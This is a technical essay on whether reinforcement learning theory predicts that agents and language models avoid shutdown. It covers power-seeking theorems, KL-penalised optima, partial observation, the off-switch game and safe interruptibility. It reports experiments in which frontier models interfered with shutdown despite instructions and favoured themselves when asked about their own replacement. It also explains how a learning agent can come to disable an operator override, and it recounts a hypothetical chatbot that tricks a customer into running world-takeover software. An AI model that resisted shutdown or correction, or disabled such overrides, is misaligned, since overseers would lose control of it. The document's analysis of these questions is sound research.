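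Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of difficulty. Their simple algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions from the current state, follows each with $m$ random playouts, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. It then repeats this at the next step. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, the total number of steps is

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k+\log_A m}$$

The effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ at which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It is roughly how far ahead one has to search before random playouts are a good enough guide. It is about as long as the episode if only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, and short if every correct action earns a reward immediately.

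In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Under a worst-case bound, learning could take about $10^{25}$ steps, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the BRIDGE environments, the bound based on the effective horizon was typically within a factor of 31 of the number of steps PPO needed. With the best cut-off, this bound also correctly predicted for 86% of the environments whether PPO would solve them.

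These results have limits. The environments are deterministic, so an agent can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some games to keep the tables manageable. The effective horizon doesn't account for generalisation, and computing it exactly requires the full table, which isn't available for a chatbot. The count of 60 failures doesn't measure how far short of the optimum PPO fell.

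In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added randomness to each game by repeating the previous action with 25% probability at every step. In more than half of these versions, always choosing the action with the highest value under a random policy still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return. They also tested an algorithm that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

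### PPO's estimates along the way

Convergence theorems for policy gradients usually assume exact gradients, but standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) checked how good these estimates are on simulated walking robots, using PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They compared the estimates with one from up to ten million steps, which they treated as the true gradient.

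The gradient estimates were only weakly correlated with the true gradient, and sometimes were unrelated to it or pointed the opposite way. They got worse on harder tasks and later in training. The agents kept improving anyway, though their reward stayed far below the maximum possible.

Two other parts of the method departed from the theory. PPO's network for predicting returns fitted its training targets well, but on one walking task its predictions differed from the true returns by about 50%. Late in training, steps that increased PPO's objective often lowered the actual reward. This happened even with far more data than usual, so noise was not the whole explanation.

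Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from details in the code, such as rescaling rewards and gradually reducing the step size. They also found that clipping doesn't keep the probability ratio within its limits. Every round of updates starts with a ratio of 1, where the clip has no effect, so the first step can carry the policy well outside those limits.

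In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) traced PPO's success to the network that predicts returns. PPO updates this network many times per batch, whereas the plain policy gradient method does so only once in each pass through the batch. When they gave the plain method more updates to this network, it matched or beat PPO on all the standard robotics benchmarks they tried. This fits the earlier finding that accurate return predictions would make the gradient estimates much less noisy.

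How close a training run comes to the optimum depends partly on choices outside the reward function and the environment. Two engineers could train agents on the same MDP and get different behavior, even though a theorem would give the same optimal policies for both.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For language models, one first has to decide which optimum to compare with. A KL penalty changes which policy is optimal, and the formula for that policy takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward. The objective is

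$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\, r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \Big]$$

Because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't generally add up to 1. Call their sum $Z$, and divide each of them by it to get a proper probability distribution:

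$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Any other policy $\pi$ falls short of it by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

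Suppose OFF, A and B are three possible answers to one prompt, the reference model chooses them with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and only A earns a reward, which is 1. For $\beta = 1$, the sum is $Z = 0.90 + 0.05e + 0.05 \approx 1.086$. For $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, so $Z \approx 1{,}102$.

| Policy | OFF | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 5% | 5% |
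| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 82.9% | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.08% | 99.9% | 0.005% |

Without a penalty, the optimal policy always chooses A. At $\beta = 1$, it chooses OFF about 83% of the time, because the reference model strongly favours OFF. A and OFF become equally likely when $e^{1/\beta} = 18$, at $\beta \approx 0.35$.

The orbit argument considers every way of shuffling the rewards, so here the reward of 1 can go to OFF, A or B. Without a penalty, the optimal policy avoids OFF in two of the three cases. At $\beta = 1$ it chooses OFF most of the time in all three, so it is "stubborn" in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. At $\beta = 0.1$ it again mostly avoids OFF in two of the three. A theorem that ignores the reference model can therefore be wrong even about the exact optimum of RLHF.

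But penalties in current training can be much weaker than in this example. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) reports a run with a coefficient of 0.001. At that value, a reward of 1 would multiply the odds of an answer by $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. The comparison is rough because the run used GRPO, a relative of PPO that rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. Still, a penalty this weak barely changes the optimum. If the trained model stays close to its starting point, the main reason must be the training process rather than the penalty.

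### How far training moves a language model

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a task with an obvious optimum. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, and measured how often each model produced it before and after training:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
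| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first model ended up almost optimal and the last one learned nothing. For the third, the formula above gives an optimum of over 98% at $\beta = 0.1$, but training reached less than 1%. Differences between the models don't explain this. When the researchers taught Qwen3-8B the quotation beforehand, reinforcement learning raised how often it produced the quotation from 43% to 100%.

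Partial credit can help a model learn a task at which it rarely succeeds at first. On one problem from a mathematics competition, a model that began with a success rate of 3.9% reached 10.2% when only a correct final answer earned a reward, and 92.2% when correct intermediate steps also earned one. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that is almost absent at the start. Their results support this for behaviour that initially occurs around 0.5% or 4% of the time. A model first trained to avoid the right answer still never gave it after further training, though it earned more partial credit.

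The same probably applies to shutdown avoidance. If a model already interferes with shutdown in a few per cent of episodes and this earns reward, training could quickly make interference the norm. But a model that never interferes won't learn to do it from a reward for the end result alone.

Training can also move a model away from the optimum. Clay and colleagues trained some models with random rewards between 0 and 1, regardless of their answers. Every answer then has the same expected reward, so better answers have no advantage over worse ones, and with any KL penalty the optimum is the starting model. Yet after about 400 steps of training on 100 mathematics prompts, one model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. Random rewards on a narrow set of prompts improved the mathematics scores of a different model, which already tended to reason correctly.

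*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both versions the same preceding text and comparing the probabilities they gave to every possible next token. These probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions with a training method that constrains the changes, and still at more than 83% with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Even where the two versions differed clearly, the trained model's most probable token was usually among the original model's top three.

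Training still changed performance a lot. On a hard mathematics competition, the constrained method raised accuracy from about 8% to 25%, and DAPO raised it to about 45%. The team then had the original model write the answers and replaced a few of its tokens with ones from a trained model. Replacing about 4% of tokens was enough to match the constrained model's accuracy, and about 8% to match DAPO's. Putting a similarly small share of the original model's tokens into the trained models' answers eliminated the gains.

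*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that the difference between trained and original models is largest at the opening of an answer and then falls sharply. Training makes certain opening words more likely, and once an answer starts that way, the original model can produce much of the rest. For one 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning added little accuracy beyond what the original reached when given the right opening.

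So a small average change in token probabilities can accompany a large change in behaviour. In the shutdown example, the choice at START is one of many steps, but it determines everything that follows. An engineer who wants to know whether training has made a model avoid shutdown has to test that choice directly.

### What tests of shutdown avoidance can tell

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on a simple task and learned partway through that a shutdown would come before they could finish. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism, some in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Results varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions.

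According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that the trials used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

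For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause by running a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reading its reasoning. When the model failed to comply despite an advance warning, it typically wrote that it had to find a way to finish its task or save its progress. When the team then stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the task, the model complied in all 1,000 trials. It also did so when told it would be wiped and replaced, and when the shutdown came after it had finished the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every trial of these versions.

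Different motives would lead to different patterns across these versions:

| What the model puts first | Unclear priorities | Shutdown has clear priority | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | resists | resists | resists |
| Finishing the task at any cost | resists | resists | complies |
| Following instructions as it understands them | may resist | complies | complies |

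The results for Gemini match the last row, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. The DeepMind team notes that Gemini could still have a weak preference for survival, and that resistance might return in a modified test. Grok 4's behaviour fits the last row less well, though the team found the instructions in Schlatter and colleagues' study less effective than its own.

The results are consistent with the models optimising. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model could see shutdown as an obstacle to its goal and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. Another replied that reasoning about one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the test gives no evidence of such a tendency. The first commenter didn't accept the distinction, because instrumental convergence is about means that are useful for many particular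 tasks.

The shutdown example supports part of each position. The agent avoids OFF only because A gives more reward, so it goes to OFF if a clear instruction makes OFF more rewarding. Ambiguous instructions can therefore explain why a model prioritized the task, while means-end reasoning explains why it then interfered with the shutdown. But a model that had learned a habit of finishing tasks during training might behave the same way without comparing outcomes.

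In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a newer system with better test scores should replace an older one. Each model answered once as the old system and once as the new one, with the same scores. The test involved no conflict between a task and a shutdown order. Most models gave inconsistent answers that favoured their assigned role in more than 40% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%.

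This avoids the earlier ambiguity but introduces another, because a model may treat arguing for its assigned role as part of the task. More reasoning also reduced the bias, with one model's rate falling from about 70% to 38%. If the bias came from careful planning to survive, we would expect more reasoning to strengthen it, or at least not nearly halve it. The bias didn't track general ability either, whereas the most capable models resisted most in Schlatter and colleagues' test.

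*Model Incrimination* argues that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, because confusion can lead to the same action. A better test for optimisation would keep the instructions clear and vary how much the model gains by avoiding shutdown. An optimiser should switch its choice when the gain outweighs the cost, as the agent in the shutdown example switches when the reward in OFF passes 1.8, while a model acting out of habit should respond much less. Even a clear result wouldn't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that this remains unclear because researchers find these cases by searching for them.

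## What changes when states are not a finite, visible list

The power-seeking theorem assumes a finite list of states and an agent that always knows which one it is in. Both assumptions concern what counts as a state, which is obvious in the shutdown example because it has only five states. Anyone applying the theorem to a real training run must first choose the states, and that choice can determine whether the theorem predicts shutdown avoidance.

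### Atari games as MDPs

Researchers often present their algorithms as methods for MDPs and then test them on Atari games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, examines how well the games fit the definition of an MDP. The obvious mapping treats the picture on the screen as the state, the joystick positions as the actions and the game emulator as the dynamics. A single picture is an incomplete state, however, because a still image from Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

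Standard software works around this. By default it repeats each action for four frames, merges the last two into one image, and passes the network the latest four such images. At 60 frames per second, that covers about a quarter of a second of play. Castro concludes that the images are only observations, the games are POMDPs, and stacking images is a way of coping with this.

Castro trained DQN on five games, with five runs per setting, and found that both the number of frames skipped and the number of images stacked had a large effect on the scores. If one image were a complete state, older images would add no information, so the effect of stacking is good evidence that it isn't. The effect of skipping is weaker evidence, because repeating an action for longer also changes how the agent explores and how many decisions it makes per game.

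By default, most implementations also clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which changes the problem because the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Given a choice between one reward of 1,000 and two rewards of 1, it will prefer the two small ones. A theorem about the optimal policy for the game's real score would therefore not describe this agent.

By default, two popular libraries end the episode when the player loses a life, and two others wait until the game is over. Castro found that this setting can also have a large effect on DQN's performance. Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man argument treats dying as entering a state that the agent never leaves, so whether losing the first of several lives counts as dying depends on which library the engineer uses.

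### Beliefs and histories

There are two standard ways to turn a partially observed problem back into an MDP. One is to use the agent's belief as the state. A belief $b$ gives the probability of each hidden state. After the agent takes action $a$ and sees observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability that the agent is in each state after the action, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in that state.

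In the earlier two-button version of the shutdown example, START and HUB look the same. From START, left leads to OFF and right leads to HUB. From HUB, left leads to A and right leads to B. Suppose each press fails one time in ten, leaving the agent where it was. The agent knows that it begins in START. It presses right and sees the same view as before, so it now believes there is a 10% chance that it is in START and a 90% chance that it is in HUB.

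With the usual rewards (1 in OFF, 2 in A, 0 in B) and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan from here is to press left until the view changes. This takes the agent to A if the first press worked and to OFF if it didn't. So an optimal agent that would rather avoid OFF still shuts itself down by mistake in one run out of ten. But an agent that maximises average reward still begins by pressing right under four of the six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to OFF, A and B.

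Beliefs are hard to compute. The agent has to know the dynamics, and each update can involve every pair of states, which means up to a trillion multiplications per step in a game with a million states. Beliefs also don't form a finite list, since the probability of being in START can be any number between 0 and 1. And we can't freely swap the rewards of two beliefs, because a belief's reward is an average of the hidden states' rewards.

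The other repair is to use the agent's whole history of observations and actions as the state. This doesn't require knowing the dynamics, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With the 18 Atari actions and only two possible observations per step, there are about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ histories after ten steps. An agent also never has the same history twice within an episode, so a table of past experience is of little use. Castro notes that the theory presented with DQN defines the state as the full history, but in practice the network received only the recent images.

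Language models come closer to using the full history. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation for standard attention, which relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. Developers therefore often cut the text to a fixed window or replace earlier turns with a summary. Either step makes observation partial again. If the user's instruction to allow shutdown falls outside the window, it can no longer influence the model directly.

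### The off-switch game with private information

Partial observation can also undermine a reassuring theorem. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see something the other doesn't.

In their main example, an AI assistant helps a person delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

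| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1.

The person and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer that any code they are asked about is modern, and approve it only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, the best possible. So an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly, and knows that the person is perfectly rational, still acts without asking half the time.

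Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the optimal assistant always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if the person sees the whole number. Always asking is optimal again if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. But if communication is limited, the assistant can ask less often than it would with no communication.

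The model has a single round, a rational person and no penalty for asking. It also counts running a script without permission as bypassing the off switch, a much milder act than fighting a shutdown. It is still a counterexample to the idea that shared goals and a rational overseer are enough to make deference optimal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds by changing the goals. It gives a small set of reward functions that guarantee the agent is corrigible (it lets people correct it or switch it off) in an adapted version of the one-round game.

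### How the choice of state changes the count

The orbit argument compares how many outcomes each action can lead to, so its result depends on which outcomes count as different. Suppose an agent presses a left or right button at each of three steps, and the reward can depend on the whole sequence. Four of the eight possible sequences begin with left and four with right. If all eight have different rewards, the highest reward follows a left first press in half of the possible assignments of those rewards, so neither first press is optimal more often across the orbit.

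Now suppose that pressing left first ends the episode. Pressing left first then leads to one history, while pressing right first still leads to four. If the five histories have different rewards, the shutdown history has the highest reward in only one fifth of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the histories.

These cases can differ only in what is recorded and what the reward depends on. If a log keeps recording presses after shutdown and the reward can depend on it, there are again four histories on each side. If instead the reward depends only on the final state, and the last press turns a lamp on or off only while the agent is still on, there are two outcomes if the agent stays on and one if it shuts down, as in the shutdown example when only the final states matter.

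| What the reward can depend on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes otherwise | Assignments that favour avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press, including presses after shutdown | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Every press until the episode ends | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Only the final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

Longer episodes widen the gap. With 50 steps, the ratio in the second row grows to about 560 trillion outcomes to one, while the shares in the other two rows stay the same. Thorstad's Dreamland uses the same freedom by splitting one shutdown state into many.

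Turner reached a similar ranking after the power-seeking paper. For optimal agents in deterministic environments, the tendency to avoid shutdown can be extremely strong if goals depend on everything the agent observes. It is moderate if they depend on states, and it disappears if they also depend on every action. Turner also realised that the proof doesn't need an MDP or full observation. It works for any agent that picks the best option from a finite set of lotteries over outcomes, provided the sets match up in the right way. This largely answers the objection that real agents can't see the state, but someone still has to specify the outcomes.

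Counting sometimes predicts behaviour in a large environment. Beal and Smith gave a chess program random scores for positions and found that it still played better the deeper it searched. A move that leads to many positions is more likely to lead to the highest random score, so the program tended to choose moves that left it more options, which is good chess. But the program scored positions at random and searched for the best score, and few trained models do either.

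### Text as the state

Yang and colleagues describe the usual choice for a language model, in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. The episode stops when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. The text only gets longer, so no state recurs, and exactly one path leads to each state.

The end token acts like the button that ends the episode. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 ordinary tokens and room for ten more tokens in its answer. Stopping now gives one finished text, while continuing can lead to more than $10^{46}$. If we assigned a different reward to each finished text at random, stopping now would almost never be optimal. Chatbots still finish their answers all the time, because real rewards don't treat every text as a separate outcome, and ten more words usually don't make a correct answer better.

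Training sometimes makes answers longer, but this isn't good evidence for the count. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth to GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, divided by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is therefore penalized by 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000.

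Samineni and colleagues also argue that this kind of training hardly counts as sequential choice. The dynamics are trivial and the reward arrives only at the end, so one can treat the whole answer as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a prompt, makes one choice and receives one reward. In their experiments on mathematical problems, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own answers, sorted into right and wrong, worked about as well as GRPO. A theorem about keeping options open has little relevance to a bandit, because the agent has no later choices to make.

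Turner discussed a similar case online with a critic of the power-seeking paper. They imagined a sales chatbot whose text appears in the world directly, so nobody can stop it from producing more. Turner argued that most reward functions over such text wouldn't favour any particular kind of output, including text that leads to people losing control of the world, because each choice leaves equally many continuations and so there are no extra options to gain. The critic replied that if the reward is the amount customers pay, the best text might trick a customer into running software that takes over the world's computers.

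Turner's point about most reward functions and the critic's point about one that a company might use can both be true. The critic's point matters more for safety, and it means that the lack of a general tendency in the text model is no evidence that a particular chatbot is safe.

When the model works as an agent, other people or programs may reply to it. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that these replies enter the text, so the transitions are no longer deterministic. One can then keep the token as the action, or treat each complete response as one action and the condition of the outside environment as the state. Under the second choice, a coding agent observes the state only partially, because it sees what its commands print but not everything on the computer. Stopping the agent's process ends its transcript, which leaves one possible history, while letting it run allows many. Whether this makes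 shutdown avoidance optimal for most rewards depends, as before, on whether the rewards distinguish between all those histories.

### The dispute over symmetries

The same critic asked Turner which environments have the symmetries the theorem requires. Turner gave several examples, including Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a robot in a room with a vase, and thought they were enough to support speculation that most relevant environments qualify. The critic wanted a simple description of all the environments that qualify, and offered some that seemed not to.

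One example was a one-way street. A car can wait in any of five places or drive on to the next, but it can't go back. If the five places have different rewards, the highest reward is further along in four cases out of five, so the car should usually leave its starting place, even though staying there keeps the most options open. Turner replied that the theorem still correctly predicts that the car will usually not end up in the last place. It also predicts that the car will usually drive on from its starting place. It doesn't predict that the best move will keep more options open. That would require waiting and driving on to lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, but a car that waits can still reach everything that a car that drives on can reach.

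The critic also proposed a Pac-Man game in which a ghost moves at random. Dying always leads to the same final screen, but a player who survives can't guarantee any particular one, because the screen includes the ghost's position. No relabelling of states can turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the exact proof fails. Few real environments are fully predictable, so this seriously limits the proof, though the tendency could still hold without it.

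The most revealing case was an action log, a device that records all the agent's choices and affects nothing else. Adding one to any environment removes the majority against shutdown, as happens in the three-step example. The critic found it absurd that a recorder could make such a difference. Turner accepted the mathematics but answered that the goals people give to AI systems are structured and rarely depend on such a log. Turner also said that an ordinary security camera wouldn't have this effect, because a destroyed agent can no longer influence what the camera records. The critic thought the physical world might contain a complete record anyway, if its present state always determines its past.

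Turner's answer is reasonable, but it makes the theorem less general. The result was originally appealing because it seemed to need no assumptions about what an agent wants. If the conclusion holds only when rewards don't depend on most details of the world, anyone applying it has to argue that the rewards in question meet that condition.

### What a network adds

A reward model with shared parameters may be unable to represent every shuffled version of a reward function. Suppose a simple reward model looks only at how much electricity the agent uses, which is 0 in OFF, 1 in A and 2 in B. It multiplies this number by a weight and adds a constant. The reward in A is then always halfway between the other two. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2, only two are possible:

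| OFF | A | B | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | OFF |

The four-to-two majority against OFF has become an even split. Sharing can also have the opposite effect. If OFF's electricity use fell between A's and B's, OFF could never be best. Real reward models are far more flexible than this, but training still makes some patterns of reward much easier to learn than others, so one can't assume that every shuffled version is equally available.

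*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) gives the example of *Freeway*, a game in which the player has to cross a road. A network policy that learns to avoid cars in one lane can apply this in the others, whereas a tabular policy has to learn each case separately. By the same logic, a network that learned to avoid or accept shutdown in a few situations might do so in many others, and the list of states and transitions would not show which ones.

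Conserva and colleagues tested how much such a list reveals about learning. Their software, Pharos, can present the same game to an agent as an image or as numbers describing the state. They trained DQN on many versions of four types of game, two with fewer than 100 states and two with millions. DQN did worse with images than with numbers in the simple grid world, but better with images in *Freeway* and *Breakout*. The states, dynamics and rewards were the same in each comparison, so the two presentations are the same problem in a purely tabular theory.

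They then tried to predict DQN's regret, the reward it missed during training compared with an optimal policy. They used three tabular measures of difficulty. One was the effective horizon, which had predicted PPO's success fairly well in the BRIDGE games. Another was based on how much worse each action is than the best one. The third was the diameter, the number of steps needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. The table gives the share of the variation in regret that each statistical model explained:

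| Data | Share explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| All games and both kinds of input | 0.09 |
| Images only | 0.3 |
| Numbers only | 0.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.96 |
| *Breakout* | 0.92 |
| *Freeway* | 0.67 |
| Simple grid | 0.42 |

The models for single games also included the kind of input as a factor. In *Freeway*, it was the only factor with a statistically significant effect. In *Frozen Lake*, a small game where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, the tabular measures mattered but the kind of input didn't.

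The overall figure of 0.09 may understate how useful tabular theory is, because it comes from a linear model that assumes each measure has the same effect in every game. The high figures for single games may overstate it, since each model had five adjustable parameters to fit one type of game. The study covers only four types of game, though PPO's results correlated strongly with DQN's (0.81).

This matters for Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem as well as the original one. Suppose A and B are equally easy to reach, but A is easy to recognise in an image and B isn't. Swapping their rewards doesn't change the optimal policy's value. But a training run might find A when A has the high reward and miss B when B has it, in which case the swap doesn't change the agent's behaviour as the theorem requires.

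## What changes when the agent must learn how its environment works

Even an agent that sees a short, complete list of states may not know where its actions lead. An agent is planning when it computes a good policy from dynamics it has been given, and learning when it finds one by acting and seeing what happens. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, placed chess and Go programs closer to planning because programmers give them the rules. Nobody has a program that specifies how the real world works, so an agent that acts there has to learn the effects of its actions.

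A planner can solve the shutdown example without taking any actions, but a learner has to try both routes from START. Every run that ends in OFF returns 9 instead of 16.2.

### Sample complexity and regret

Theorists measure the cost of learning in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of episodes an algorithm needs before it can deliver, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Regret is the expected return that the agent gives up along the way. If it follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

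$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V^* - V^{\pi_k} \big)$$

If an agent goes to OFF in its first 50 runs of the shutdown example and to A in every later run, its regret is $50 \times 7.2 = 360$.

For a table with $S$ states and $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the sample complexity as

$$N \approx \frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

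apart from constants and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee a better result for every environment of that size.

Steier applies the formula to CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Cutting each into ten ranges gives $10^4$ states. Suppose that an episode lasts 200 steps, each step with the pole upright earns 1, and we would accept a policy that falls short of the best by 20. Then

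$$N \approx \frac{10^4 \times 2 \times 200^3}{20^2} = 4 \times 10^8$$

That is 400 million episodes, or about 50 years of practice at 50 steps per second. The matching bound on regret, $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, is uninformative for the first 4 million episodes because it exceeds the total reward the agent could have earned.

Standard algorithms learn CartPole far faster than this, because the formula covers the hardest environment of a given size. Steier also gives bounds that shrink when the best action in each state beats the others by a clear margin. If the smallest margin is $\Delta$, the number of episodes can fall to about $H^2/\Delta^2$, which is 40,000 for a margin of 1. But an agent can usually correct one wrong push in CartPole, so many of the margins are close to zero.

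The table also grows quickly. A fifth measurement would multiply the number of states by ten, and a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible states. For CartPole, Steier suggests replacing the table with a weighted sum of five features, for which the bound is $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ with $d = 5$. With the numbers above, this comes to 500 million episodes, slightly more than with the table, because the episode length is now raised to the fourth power. Finer measurements don't increase this number, though. The bound holds only if the features capture the environment, which someone has to check.

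### Safe interruptibility

Some safety theorems stay in the tabular setting but let the agent start without knowing how its environment works. The best known is in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting earns, and the robot learns to stay inside, which was not intended.

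Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, a fixed interruption policy chooses the agent's actions for a while. The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if it approaches the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted the agent again, even though the agent learns from interrupted experience. This has to hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy.

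Q-learning has this property, but a similar algorithm called Sarsa does not. The two differ only in the estimate of the return towards which they move a table entry:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose that in the shutdown example an operator overrides the agent in HUB with probability $\theta$ and sends it to B. Q-learning uses the best entry for HUB, 18, so it values going there at 16.2 however often the operator steps in. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, including overrides, so it values going there at $16.2(1-\theta)$. Once $\theta$ exceeds $4/9$, this is less than the 9 for going to OFF, and Sarsa learns to avoid HUB. If START had an action that disabled the override with little loss of reward, Sarsa would learn to use it.

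The repair, called "Safe Sarsa", changes only the term $a'$. After an interruption, it draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, even though the agent couldn't carry out that action. Its estimates then converge to the same values as Q-learning's.

The result depends on how the software records the button press. If it records the press as the end of the episode, with no reward afterwards, the press is part of the environment, and Q-learning will learn to avoid it just as it learns to avoid OFF. The theorem also covers only an agent that someone overrides and then lets continue, not one that someone switches off for good.

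### What the proof requires of exploration

The proof for Q-learning needs several conditions besides bounded rewards and suitable step sizes:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. (The shutdown example qualifies only if someone returns the agent to START after each run.)
- The agent's own policy explores less and less, and in the limit always picks the action with the highest entry.
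- The interrupted agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The probability that a button press takes effect rises towards 1, slowly enough to allow that exploration.

The last condition is awkward because it requires the button to fail sometimes. If the override in HUB always worked, the agent would never see A, the table entry for A would stay at its initial value of zero, and HUB would look worthless. Q-learning would then choose OFF too.

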